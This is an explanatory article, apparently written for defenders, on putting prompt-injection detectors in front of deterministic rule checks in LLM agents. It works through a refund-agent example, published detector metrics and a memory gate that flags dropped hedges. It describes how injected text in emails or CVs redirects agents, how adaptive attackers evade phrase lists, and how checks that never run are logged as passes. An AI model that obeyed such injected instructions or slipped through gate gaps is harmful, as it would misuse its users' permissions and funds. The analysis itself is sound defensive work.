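# Probabilistic input detectors in front of deterministic checks in language model pipelines

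## Detectors, phrase lists and deterministic checks in a language model pipeline

A large language model is a program that continues text. To use one for practical tasks, developers wrap it in ordinary software that gathers the input, passes it to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as sending an email or making a payment. This combination is usually called an agent. An agent reads text from strangers and acts with its user's permissions, so developers add safeguards. Two types matter most here. A detector reads text and estimates whether it shows an attack or a failure. A deterministic check is a rule in code that tests structured values directly, such as whether an amount of money is at most 100.

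Many systems put a probabilistic detector in front of a deterministic check. The pair may not be safer than the check alone, because a detector can miss attacks and flag harmless text, and the harm from these errors depends on where the detector sits and what the software does with flagged text. Developers also build detectors from past attacks, so it is unclear how well they catch new ones. Where a rule in code can decide the matter, another question is how much detection achieves compared with formal enforcement, which means blocking every action that breaks an explicitly written rule, with code or a solver (and no language model) evaluating the rule. The eight cases in the following sections bear on these questions of placement, generalisation and comparison with enforcement.

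### One request, from text to action

Suppose an office manager tells an AI assistant to pay the caterer's invoice that arrived this morning. The software combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and sends both to the model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named parameters. This first call searches the mailbox. Code runs the search and adds the email to the model's context, the text that the model reads at each step. The model then proposes a second tool call, a payment with a recipient and an amount of 80, and code runs it to send the money.

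*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on a live assistant, defines the agent loop formally. At step *t* the software builds the model's input from the context *C_t*, and the model proposes an action *u_t*. If *u_t* is a tool call, a gate maps (*C_t*, *u_t*) to allow, review or block. An allowed call runs and the software adds its result to the next context, a call marked for review waits for a human, and a blocked call never runs. In an undefended agent, the gate always returns "allow".

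A safeguard can stand at four points along this route:

- on the user's message, before the model reads it
- on retrieved content, such as the email, when it arrives
- on the proposed tool call, before code runs it
- on the model's answer, before the user sees it

Red Hat, a software company, calls safeguards on incoming text input guardrails, those on tool calls runtime guardrails and those on answers output guardrails. The same kind of component can serve at several points. *MAS-Guard* (2026) puts a language model with classification instructions at these three points, and each returns either allow or block. The material to inspect differs between points. Before the model proposes a payment, there is only free text, without a separate recipient or amount that code can compare, so a limit on the amount belongs at the tool call.

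Even there, it covers only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and compares eight designs, one with no control and seven with controls in different places. One design combines the agent software's own permission system with a gateway in front of its tool servers. When this design was tested, all seven tool calls met a check, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without one. The test replayed a fixed script and exercised four of the 15 paths, so the paper's account of the other 11 rests on analysis.

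Designers must also decide what the system does with a detector's result. *RAISED* (2026) describes a set-up where Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, scores every new tool response, and the software replaces the entire response with a notice when the safety score falls below 0.5. A false alarm on the caterer's email would remove the invoice, and the bill would go unpaid. Zhao and colleagues take a milder approach and use their detector's result as one more input to the gate's rules. Designers also need a policy for when the detector itself fails. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a layered defence for agents, lets text through by default when the inspection crashes or times out.

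### Prompt injection

Most of these safeguards address prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect a model from its user's task by placing instructions in content the model reads. The attacker can write the instructions into the user input (direct injection) or put them in a web page, file or email that the agent retrieves (indirect injection). If the caterer's email contained a demand to pay a different account, the office manager would still be an honest user, and the attacker would never have accessed the system. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening model approves it.

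Older systems also treated data as commands, and engineers fixed some of them by separating the two. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone switches once took control signals on the same line that carried voices, until a redesign moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input ran as part of a query. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction.

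A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token. Developers can label the parts, and training can teach a model to give the labels weight, but nothing in the mechanism enforces them. Labels do seem to matter. In the assistant that Zhao and colleagues tested, group-chat messages entered the context under the user's role, while tool outputs had their own role. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against all five models, whereas email attacks, which arrived under the tool role, succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. The two groups used different attack techniques, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the label's effect.

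David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He is particularly wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

That advice is easy to misread because a list of bad phrases is also deterministic in the usual sense: the same input always gives the same output. Zhao and colleagues call both layers of their defence deterministic, the one that matches patterns in the prompt and the one that applies rules to structured information about each tool call.

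In the caterer's invoice example, a phrase list (a detector made of fixed words, phrases or regular expressions, which are search patterns) might look in the email for wording that tells a model to disregard its instructions. It will return the same answer for the same email every time, but wording is only a proxy for whether the email tries to redirect the assistant. An attacker who chooses other words gets past the list, and the list may flag an honest newsletter about computer security.

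A rule that the amount must be at most 100 reads the number in the tool call. It allows 80 and blocks 4,000. The property it is meant to decide is the one it computes, and nothing in the email can alter the comparison. (It can alter the number that the model proposes, which is why the rule is there.)

The rule enforces nothing else, though, so a payment of 90 to the attacker's account satisfies it. Stopping that payment requires another rule, perhaps on provenance, the record of where a value such as the account number came from. Some properties are hard to write as rules. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares each proposed call with a set of expected calls that a separate planner derives from the user's instruction alone. It uses exact string matching to block calls to unexpected tools. If the tool is expected but a parameter differs, a language model makes a probabilistic judgment about whether the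 call fits the user's intent, because exact matching would block legitimate calls over harmless differences, such as how a model writes a date.

A rule that searches a shell command for dangerous-looking strings still decides by wording, even at the tool call, and does not check the property itself. The gate in *LivePI* mixes such patterns with rules on values, so its results reflect both kinds of rule. With both the prompt filter and the gate active and GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero, and the gate interrupted 9 of 899 tool calls on harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues caution that they tailored the policy to the benchmark's attacks, with seven custom rules. Because both layers were active, the drop to zero also doesn't show how much the prompt filter contributed.

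### Kinds of detector and what they cost to run

*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts them into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based designs. It helps to split the model-based group in two, which gives four kinds of detector.

Phrase lists are almost free. Liang and colleagues put a scan with regular expressions at under a millisecond, with no charge for model use.

An embedding detector turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and looks up its nearest neighbours among stored examples. *OneShield* (2025) describes how NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots, uses this procedure. Each check requires one pass through a small encoder plus the lookup. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses an encoder with 33 million parameters and treats 100 milliseconds as the ceiling for real-time use. An embedding detector handles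 paraphrase better than a phrase list does, but an attack whose meaning is unlike anything in the store has no close neighbour, as Munirathinam points out in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

A trained detector learns from labelled examples and is usually a small classifier that returns a score. Its running time varies considerably with its design. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) measured a median time of 49 milliseconds for the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, and 0.13 milliseconds for a linear classifier that adds up weights for short character sequences.

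The slowest option is to prompt a general language model to act as a judge. One such judge in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) took about 1.5 seconds. Corll stresses that this option is also a security risk, because a detector that follows instructions can be swayed by the text it inspects.

Designers often run the less expensive kind of check first and send only the remaining inputs to the more expensive kind. In Liang and colleagues' version, the scripted rules alone caught between 3.2% and 48.4% of attacks across four test sets, with no false alarms. With two parallel model calls after the rules, the system caught between 82.0% and 100%, with false alarms on 3.2% of harmless items. Inspections in that run took about 5 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent each.

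The label "rule-based" doesn't reliably indicate how much delay a system adds. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a system that used only rules added practically no delay to a robot's task, while two others classed as rule-based added 7.6 and 22.8 seconds because they used a language model for key steps.

### Counting the errors

Corll's comparison shows how the basic measures work. The test set held 248 attacks and 276 harmless items.

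| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless items flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 238 | 10 | 31 | 96.0% | 88.5% | 11.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 110 | 138 | 14 | 44.4% | 88.7% | 5.1% |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, which is 238 of 248 for the linear classifier. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 31 of 276. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, 238 of 269. Corll built the linear classifier's training data around the same languages and attack categories as the test set, while Prompt Guard 2 was used as released. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap in recall.

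Corll also reports 14.1% recall and 99.2% precision for a list of 75 hand-written patterns. Those figures cannot both come from this test set, because that recall means 35 caught attacks, and a single false alarm would then lower precision to 97.2%. The general pattern of few false alarms and very many misses still agrees with what Liang and colleagues found for scripted rules.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Nearly half of Corll's items were attacks. If only 10 in 1,000 messages were attacks and the linear classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 111 harmless messages. Only about 8% of the messages it flagged would be attacks.

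Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested an earlier Meta classifier, Prompt-Guard-86M, on the kind of documents a system retrieves to answer questions. The classifier caught 90.0% of the attacks but also flagged 69.0% of the harmless documents, since ordinary how-to text is full of instructions. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions, apparently because they contained alarming keywords.

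The threshold is the score at which a detector flags an input. Raising it usually reduces false alarms. On 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks, Corll's linear classifier flagged 51.9% at its normal threshold and 12.3% at a much higher one. But a higher threshold can never catch more attacks, and it normally catches fewer. Some designers first decide how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), for example, looks for a threshold that flags at most 3% of clean text.

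All these numbers are valid only if they were measured on a held-out set, meaning test items that nobody used to build or adjust the detector. This is easy to get wrong. Corll found 18.6% of the evaluation items in the training data of one early baseline. Munirathinam's detector of sudden changes in writing style made no errors on a synthetic benchmark released with the same paper, but on 50 fresh business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained injected instructions.

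An attack that a detector misses can still fail. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal, and many attempts fail even with no detector present. In Liang and colleagues' tests, OpenCode, an undefended coding agent, carried out the unauthorised action in 16.8% of 250 attack cases.

Both rates can change sharply under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker responds to the defence. Munirathinam tested a detector that compares text with known attack sequences. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the 20 after an adversary who knew its scoring table revised them. The sample is small, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute. To account for such revisions, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports attack success on the first attempt separately from success on any attempt. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed on the first attempt and 25 more succeed after revision, the rates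 are 5% and 30%.

Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, argued from this that a filter which works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and find it. The argument is weaker where a successful attack does little harm, and Willison grants that 95% may be enough for some applications. It does not apply to the limit on payments, because the rule will reject every call for 4,000 that reaches it, even if an attacker revises the email a thousand times.

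## A refund agent: what a detector changes in four arrangements

A constructed example makes the effect of placement easy to count. A shop's agent issues refunds through a tool call with an order number, an amount and a payee account, and the shop allows refunds of at most 100. Over some period the agent proposes 100,150 refund calls:

- 100,000 are legitimate: they are within the limit and go to the right customer.
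- 100 result from prompt injection and exceed the limit.
- 50 result from prompt injection and stay within the limit, but name the attacker's account as the payee.

A detector reads the text that led to each call. It catches 90% of the attacks of either kind and flags 1% of legitimate calls. The limit check compares the amount with 100 without error, but the shop has no rule about payees. None of these numbers comes from a real system, and the 1% false positive rate is lower than both rates in Corll's comparison.

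The shop can arrange the two components in four ways:

- The detector works alone, and the software blocks every call it flags.
- The detector triggers the check: the software runs the limit check only on flagged calls and blocks those that exceed the limit.
- The check runs on every call, and there is no detector.
- Both run on every call, and either can block it.

| Arrangement | Stopped, 90% recall | Missed, 90% recall | Stopped, 30% recall | Missed, 30% recall | Legitimate calls blocked |
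|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 135 | 15 | 45 | 105 | 1,000 |
| Detector triggers the check | 90 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 0 |
| Check on every call | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Either can block | 145 | 5 | 115 | 35 | 1,000 |

On its own, the detector blocks 1,000 honest customers and stops 135 attacks, so only about 12% of the calls it blocks are attacks. If the detector instead triggers the limit check, no honest customers are blocked, because the check clears all 1,000 false alarms. But the check also clears the 45 wrong-payee calls that the detector flagged correctly, because their amounts are within the limit, and it never runs on the 10 over-limit calls that the detector missed. The shop therefore stops 90 attacks, compared with the 100 it would stop by running the limit check on every call without a detector.

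If the detector's recall is 30%, the trigger arrangement stops only 30 attacks, while running the check on every call still stops 100. A recall that low is plausible, since Corll measured 44.4% for Prompt Guard 2.

The number of missed attacks understates the difference, because some misses cost far more than others. When the check runs on every call, each of the 50 missed refunds is at most 100, so the shop can't lose more than 5,000. When the detector triggers the check, 10 calls get through with no limit on the amount. If they average 4,000, they cost the shop 40,000 on top of the wrong-payee refunds.

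Letting the detector block refunds on its own stops 45 attacks that the limit check would allow, but it also blocks 1,000 customers, or about 22 for each extra attack stopped. At 30% recall, it blocks about 67 customers for each extra attack stopped. This may be acceptable if a flagged refund only waits an hour for a person to review it. The shop might do better to add a second rule that compares the payee with the account that paid for the order. In the example, this rule would stop all 50 wrong-payee calls and block nobody else. A real shop would need exceptions, such as for customers who have closed the account they paid from.

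### Recall when the detector triggers the check

The result for the trigger follows from a product of two shares:

recall = (share of attacks that the detector flags) × (share of flagged attacks that the check blocks)

In the example, the arrangement's recall is 135/150 × 90/135, or 60%. The second factor is the check's recall on flagged attacks, which can differ from its recall on all attacks. This arrangement stops only attacks that the check would have stopped by itself, so a trigger can't raise recall above the check's own level. It lowers recall whenever the detector misses an attack that the check would have caught.

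Medicine has long used the same arrangement, called serial or conditional testing. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, point out that a false negative on the first test keeps the second from being used, so a poor first test harms the sequence even if the second is excellent. Doctors accept this risk because the later test may be expensive or hard on the patient, as a biopsy is.

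Serial testing also reduces false alarms, because a refund is blocked only if both tests flag it. Suppose the shop replaced its limit check with a language model that judges each refund and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. If the judge ran on every call, it would block 2,000 legitimate refunds. If it ran only on calls the detector flagged, it would block about 20, provided the two make errors independently. The limit check raises no false alarms, so putting a detector in front of it doesn't bring this benefit.

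### Misses when either can block

When either component can block a call, an attack succeeds only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = (share of attacks that the check misses) × (share of those that the detector also misses)

This gives 50/150 × 5/50, or 1 in 30. The detector's recall on the attacks that the check lets through is what matters, and its overall recall may be a poor guide to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the value of any second check depends on its miss rate on what the first check misses.

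The refund example assumes that the detector is equally good at catching both kinds of attack, so the two components' misses are independent. If the detector instead catches all 100 over-limit calls but only 35 of the 50 wrong-payee calls, its recall is still 90%, but 15 attacks get past both components instead of 5. If it catches 85 over-limit calls and all 50 wrong-payee calls, its recall is again 90%, and no attacks get past both components.

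A veterinary study, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives the general formulas for two dependent tests. With recalls *r₁* and *r₂*, and with *c* as the covariance of the two results among true cases, the recall is:

- *r₁r₂ + c* when both tests must be positive
- 1 − [(1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r₂*) + *c*] when one positive result is enough

Independence means *c* is zero. When *c* is positive, the tests tend to catch and miss the same cases, which helps the first arrangement and hurts the second. People often assume independence for convenience. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that the assumption simplifies the mathematics and that test manufacturers typically don't report dependencies.

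Fanshawe and colleagues show that two tests with 90% recall each reach 99.0% together if they are independent, but only 92.2% if their results have a correlation of 0.75. They also looked at patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers, and the second also missed the tenth, so repeating the test added no recall. It did produce 48 more false positives among 1,299 healthy patients. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate.

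In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether the miss rates of combined layers multiply, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 regular expressions over the text of the action. Yang calls it deterministic, but it is a phrase list in the sense used here. The other layers were language models acting as judges. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and Yang observed 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would give 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, so they shared many of their mistakes.

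Yang notes that the confidence intervals are too wide for these data to establish independence between rules and judges, and that no attacker adapted to the gates. On a set of actions that the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 46 of 87. Even if it were fully independent, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer misses.

The study also shows why a gate's accuracy on its own is a bad guide to what it adds. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to human review as misses. But when the pack was added to any three of the judges, it caught nothing that the judges and the original rules had missed.

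Yang's miss rates also depend on how human review is counted. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those actions count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't. A shop that holds flagged refunds for review but has nobody to review them should use the higher figure.

Similar evidence suggests that two different kinds of detector complement each other better than two of the same kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes screening for dangerous conversations with Claude models, and compares separate classifier models with a probe, a small linear detector that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and a probe with a small classifier outperformed a pair of classifiers that used more compute.

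An attacker who learns the refund limit can keep the amounts in all 150 manipulated calls within it, and the check then stops none of them, with or without a trigger. A detector that can block calls still stops 135 of them. That gives the shop good reason to accept the false alarms, although the check does cap the loss on each call.

### What a trigger saves

The usual reason for running a check only on flagged input is to save computing time. If comparing an amount with a limit takes 10 microseconds (an assumed figure), checking all 100,150 calls takes about one second. The trigger cuts the number of checks to 1,135 and saves nearly all of that second, but the detector has to read every call. This takes 13 seconds at the 0.13 milliseconds per call that Corll measured for a linear classifier, and about 82 minutes at the 49 milliseconds of Prompt Guard 2.

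The trigger arrangement's average time per call is the detector's time plus the flagged share of calls times the check's time. With about 1% of calls flagged, a trigger saves time only if the check takes at least slightly longer than the detector. A shop that already runs a detector for another purpose might ignore the detector's time, but the trigger would still save only one second per 100,000 refunds.

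The sums change when the second stage is expensive. A language model judge that takes 1.5 seconds per call would need almost 42 hours for all the refunds and about 28 minutes for the flagged ones. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity tasks, measured savings of this sort. A fast first stage decided which cases a slower model would review. The table shows average times per case:

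| Task | Cases sent to the slow model | Both stages | Slow model on every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7 of 1,000 | 65 ms | 635 ms |
| Agent risk | 21 of 236 | 133 ms | 568 ms |
| Java code review | 89 of 251 | 335 ms | 616 ms |

The saving shrinks as the first stage passes on more cases, because each of those cases goes through both stages. In code review, the slowest 5% of cases took at least 877 milliseconds with both stages, only slightly better than 951 milliseconds with the slow model alone.

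The loss of recall remains, however, and it can be severe for attacks that the first stage has not seen. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested detectors for attacks on websites. One of them, Jev, would cost about $93,000 a year for a service with ten million requests a day, which is a reason to put a cheaper stage in front of it. Running on all traffic, Jev flagged 99% of path traversal attacks, a family absent from the training data. When a model based on short character sequences chose the 20% of traffic that Jev would see, only 19% of these attacks were flagged. With ModernBERT, a small language model, as the first stage, 79% were flagged.

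A rule-based first stage, which needed no attack data for training, did much better on path traversal and kept 97%. But on a set of recent exploits, the same arrangement flagged 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. It flagged only 29% of the authentication bypasses in that set, because the rules scored most of them zero, the same as ordinary traffic.

Some cascades avoid part of this loss by letting the first stage decide the clear cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on a probe's score and sends the uncertain cases between them to a prompted language model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how companies screen their traffic, the probe passes about 8% of traffic to the language model, and the cascade performs better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. This doesn't contradict the limit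 on a trigger's recall, because the first stage here can reach a positive verdict without the second, which a pure trigger cannot do.

### When a model supplies the check's inputs

The limit check is exact because code reads the amount directly from the tool call. Some systems put a language model between the action and the rule. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a security request in ordinary language, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model turns the request into a Python policy function and a set of formal conditions. The system tests the function, and then a program verifier tries to prove that the postconditions hold when the function ends if the preconditions hold when it starts.

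The proof covers the function but not the values it receives. At run time, a language model extracts those values from the agent's inputs and outputs. Miculicich and colleagues chose this design because the data may be unstructured and extraction by code would be less flexible. The extraction can involve a fair amount of inference. In one example from their prompts, the text gives one recipient's email address and another recipient's name, and the expected output contains addresses for both.

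If the refund agent worked this way and the model extracted an acceptable amount for 5 of the 100 over-limit calls, the rule would stop the other 95. Proving the rule correct would not change that number. If the model also extracted an amount over the limit in 0.1% of the legitimate calls, the rule would block 100 honest customers. The model reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so its errors may not be random.

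A shop can avoid this by checking the same parameter that the payment code will use and making sure its value doesn't change after the check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how a system can approve one set of arguments and then run a rewritten set.

VeriGuard's results are still strong. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, it reduced the average attack success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. A language model that received the same information and judged compliance directly also reached zero, but the agent completed more legitimate tasks with VeriGuard (63.3%) than with that model (40.2%).

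VeriGuard's errors are easier to see on Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether a web agent respects rules about what particular users may do. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard caught 99.0% of the forbidden actions, but the rules permitted nearly 9% of the actions it denied. A correct policy with correct inputs would make neither kind of error, so the policy, the extraction or both must have been wrong, but the results do not show which. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that a person has to confirm that the generated conditions match what the user meant.

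The benefit of a correct verdict also depends on how the system responds to it. Attacks still succeeded in 11.9% of cases on average when VeriGuard only reported a violation to the agent and prompted it for a new plan, but the rate dropped to about zero when VeriGuard also halted the offending tool call.

### Checks that did not run

In the trigger arrangement, the check stays idle on most calls by design. Checks can also fail to run because of a fault or a rule elsewhere in the system, and the records may not show this. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied 13 automatic checks on an agent that generates interactive artifacts from users' requests. The checks were meant to establish whether the artifacts worked, and did not look for attacks or inspect payments. Some read the source code, and others loaded the artifact in a browser and tried it out.

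The software that ran the browser checks skipped any build it classified as unsafe to probe and recorded the skip as a pass. Across four test runs, it skipped between 15.6% and 16.6% of the broken builds and at most 0.3% of the acceptable ones. As in the refund example, a check's recall in operation is the share of broken builds it runs on times its recall on those builds. That share was about 0.84, so no check that depended on probing a live build could catch more than about 84% of the broken ones. A fixed rule rather than a detector caused these skips, but they reduce recall in the same way. The rule was worse in one respect, because it was far more likely to skip a broken build than an acceptable one.

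The numbers come from one deployment, and the four runs may share some builds. "Broken" means that a vision model rejected the build or a user reported a fault, so some labels are probably wrong. Weak checks, not the 84% ceiling, limited this suite, so running every check on every build would have improved the records more than the results. The most informative check, which looked for script errors, ran on every build and fired on 63 of 235 broken ones. Three checks fired on at least 96% of both broken and acceptable builds. A check for blank screens fired on none of the 90 builds people had labelled blank.

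*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a more complete failure. A release gate was supposed to block new versions of a system that searches stored sensor readings for defined conditions if they failed its checks. One run finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass. However, one group of checks, meant to confirm that the detection rules did not trigger when they shouldn't, had run neither of its two cases, and another group had run only six of eight. A database had not been ready, so the cases that needed it produced errors. The gate excluded those cases before counting violations, found none, and passed. This went on for about two weeks.

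The repair added a third result, "unable to determine", which fails the build. The gate now also compares the number of cases that ran with the expected number, which it derives from the case definitions so that it stays correct when someone adds a case. The next build failed on the same six of eight. Jeon also recommends testing any such gate with an input on which nothing runs, because a rule that only counts violations will pass that input. The account covers one anonymised deployment, which outsiders can't inspect, but the fault follows from the logic of the rule and is easy to reproduce. Jeon later found the same fault in a checker written for the paper's own repository.

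The repaired gate still doesn't test whether a check that runs is effective. Separate work on the same system found a detection rule that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If the rule had stopped firing, the gate would still have passed.

The refund agent's log needs the same third result, "not examined". When the detector triggers the check, a log with only "blocked" and "passed" would show 90 blocked calls and 100,060 passed ones. A log that also records whether the check ran would show 90 blocked calls, 1,045 that the check examined and allowed, and 99,015 that it never examined. The 10 unlimited refunds are in the last group. The shop can't treat "not examined" as a failure, as Jeon's gate does, because that would block almost every customer. If the check runs on every call, the shop can block any refund that has no result from the limit check.

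## FACTWASH: a word list extended from its own misses

The refund limit works because the tool call contains a number that code can compare. Many properties have no such number. Whether a sentence expresses doubt, for example, depends entirely on its wording, so a developer who wants to check for doubt without a language model has to use a phrase list. Factwash, an open-source tool from 2026, is such a list. Its developer added phrases it had missed and then measured how well the longer list worked on new text.

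### How a rumour becomes a fact

An agent can't keep every conversation in its context, so memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to condense conversations into short facts that the agent can retrieve later. This rewriting can keep a claim but drop who made it or how sure they were. In one test, mem0 received the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and stored it as a fact that Alice had been promoted to admin, adding a date of late July or early August 2026 that wasn't in the source.

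An agent may then act on the stored fact. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false record that Alice was an admin and had them decide on access requests. When the record was worded as plain fact, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. With "probably" in the wording, they granted between 0% and 40%, and with a note that nobody had verified the claim, at most 1%. The memory was the only evidence the models had in these scenarios. In another test, three of the models could also consult a reliable directory, and they made no wrong grants. Where such a directory exists, looking up the answer is safer than controlling how the memory is worded.

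Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same drift towards certainty in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, where they had five models rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, 12.5% to 75.3% of outputs changed the expressed certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. A language model judged these changes, but it agreed with the average human judgment more closely than individual annotators typically did.

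*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on clinical notes. About two in five of the uncertain findings that the models kept in their summaries or patient-friendly versions became definite statements. Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty lowered that rate, but only to about 24% at best. The failure is therefore not limited to one memory product, although its frequency varies a great deal.

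### One memory passes through the gate

Factwash sits between the rewriting model and the memory store and compares each proposed memory (a "write") with its source. For example, the source might read "Alice has admin. Not sure though." and the proposed memory might read "Alice has admin."

1. The gate looks for the source sentence that makes the same claim. It compares content words and accepts a match when the overlap reaches 0.25. Here the first sentence matches.
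2. It searches the source for cues. For hedges, it reads the matched sentence and its neighbours, because people often add their doubts afterwards, and it finds "not sure". For negation and attribution, it reads only the matched sentence, so the "not" in the next sentence doesn't count as a denial that Alice has admin.
3. It searches the memory for a cue of the same class. There is no hedge left, so the gate raises a flag that names the loss and shows the words that triggered it.

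If the memory shares too few words with every source sentence, the gate can't compare them and returns UNCHECKABLE, which is never a pass. This serves the same purpose as the "unable to determine" result that Jeon added to the release gate. Without it, a model could get a memory past the gate by rewriting it beyond recognition. The danger is greatest when models rewrite a memory several times. The gate flags the step that drops the last cue, but the memory can also drift too far from the source to be compared.

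A later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), calls the gate deterministic, but only in the sense that the same source and memory always produce the same flags. The gate finds words that usually indicate doubt or attribution, and does not determine whether a memory misrepresents its source.

In a run on mem0, the gate flagged five of the eight memories that mem0 produced from hedged hearsay, but also one of the five produced from confident, well-sourced statements. The source for that one memory referred to a "system of record" for user permissions, and "record" was one of the gate's cues.

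Passing the gate also doesn't guarantee that an agent will treat the memory with caution. Kwon found that most models acted on a claim containing "reportedly" as readily as on a flat assertion, so an agent may still grant the access even when the memory keeps the source's hedge.

### From 25% to 92%, then 14%

The developer wrote 29 test items designed to defeat the list, which at first caught 25% of the bad memories among them. After the developer looked at the misses and added forty terms, recall on the same items rose to 92%.

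A new set of 22 items, written after this extension, gave a very different result. The longer list caught two of the 14 bad memories in the set, or 14%.

With two successes in 14, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 2% to 43%, so chance alone can't plausibly explain the fall from 92%. Recall on the first set before the extension was 25%, which is well within that interval, so the results are compatible with the forty terms adding almost nothing outside the set that supplied them. The second set may also have been harder than the first, since the same person wrote both and knew the list better by then.

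The developer next looked for terms in large collections of annotated text instead of in the tool's own misses. The developer kept a term only if it fired at least ten times and at least 60% of the sentences it newly caught carried the relevant annotation. Fixing this rule in advance prevents a developer from choosing terms because they happen to suit the test. Three rounds of mining raised recall on the second set from two of the 14 to four (29%).

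The rule may also help explain why the gain was so small. A phrase has to be fairly common to fire ten times, and the remaining misses included "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is", which are probably uncommon in biomedical papers and political news. Relaxing the rule would admit rarer phrases, but with less evidence that they indicate doubt.

The developer examined 12 known misses to see whether poor matching between memories and source sentences had caused them. Better matching would have caught at most one. In ten, the gate had found the right sentence but the list lacked the phrase. Of the other two, one was an item written to defeat string matching, and one involved an inference that no matcher could recover.

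### Closed and open classes

The developer's explanation is that only some meanings have a limited set of common expressions. Explicit negation is nearly a closed class. English marks it mostly with a few words such as "not", "no" and "never", so a list can cover most cases and keep working on new text. Hedging and attribution are open classes. A speaker can express doubt with "possibly", "don't quote me on this" or "that's what I heard in the lift", and can always invent another way.

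To test this, the developer used 105,596 sentences in which other researchers had marked the relevant cues. The sentences came from biomedical papers, encyclopedic text and news, and the developer tuned the lists and measured performance on separate documents. Recall was 0.94 for negation, 0.66 for hedges and 0.49 for attribution. Negation had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.91, which implies a precision of about 0.88. Kwon summarises recall on hedging and attribution as levelling off "near half", which fits attribution but somewhat understates the result for hedging.

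These figures measure whether a list recognises a cue in a single sentence. The gate's task is harder because it has to find cues in two texts, the source and the memory. If it misses a hedge in the source, it won't detect that the memory has dropped it, and if it misses a hedge in the memory, it may wrongly flag that hedge as dropped. A longer list can reduce both errors, but every ambiguous term on it can cause new ones.

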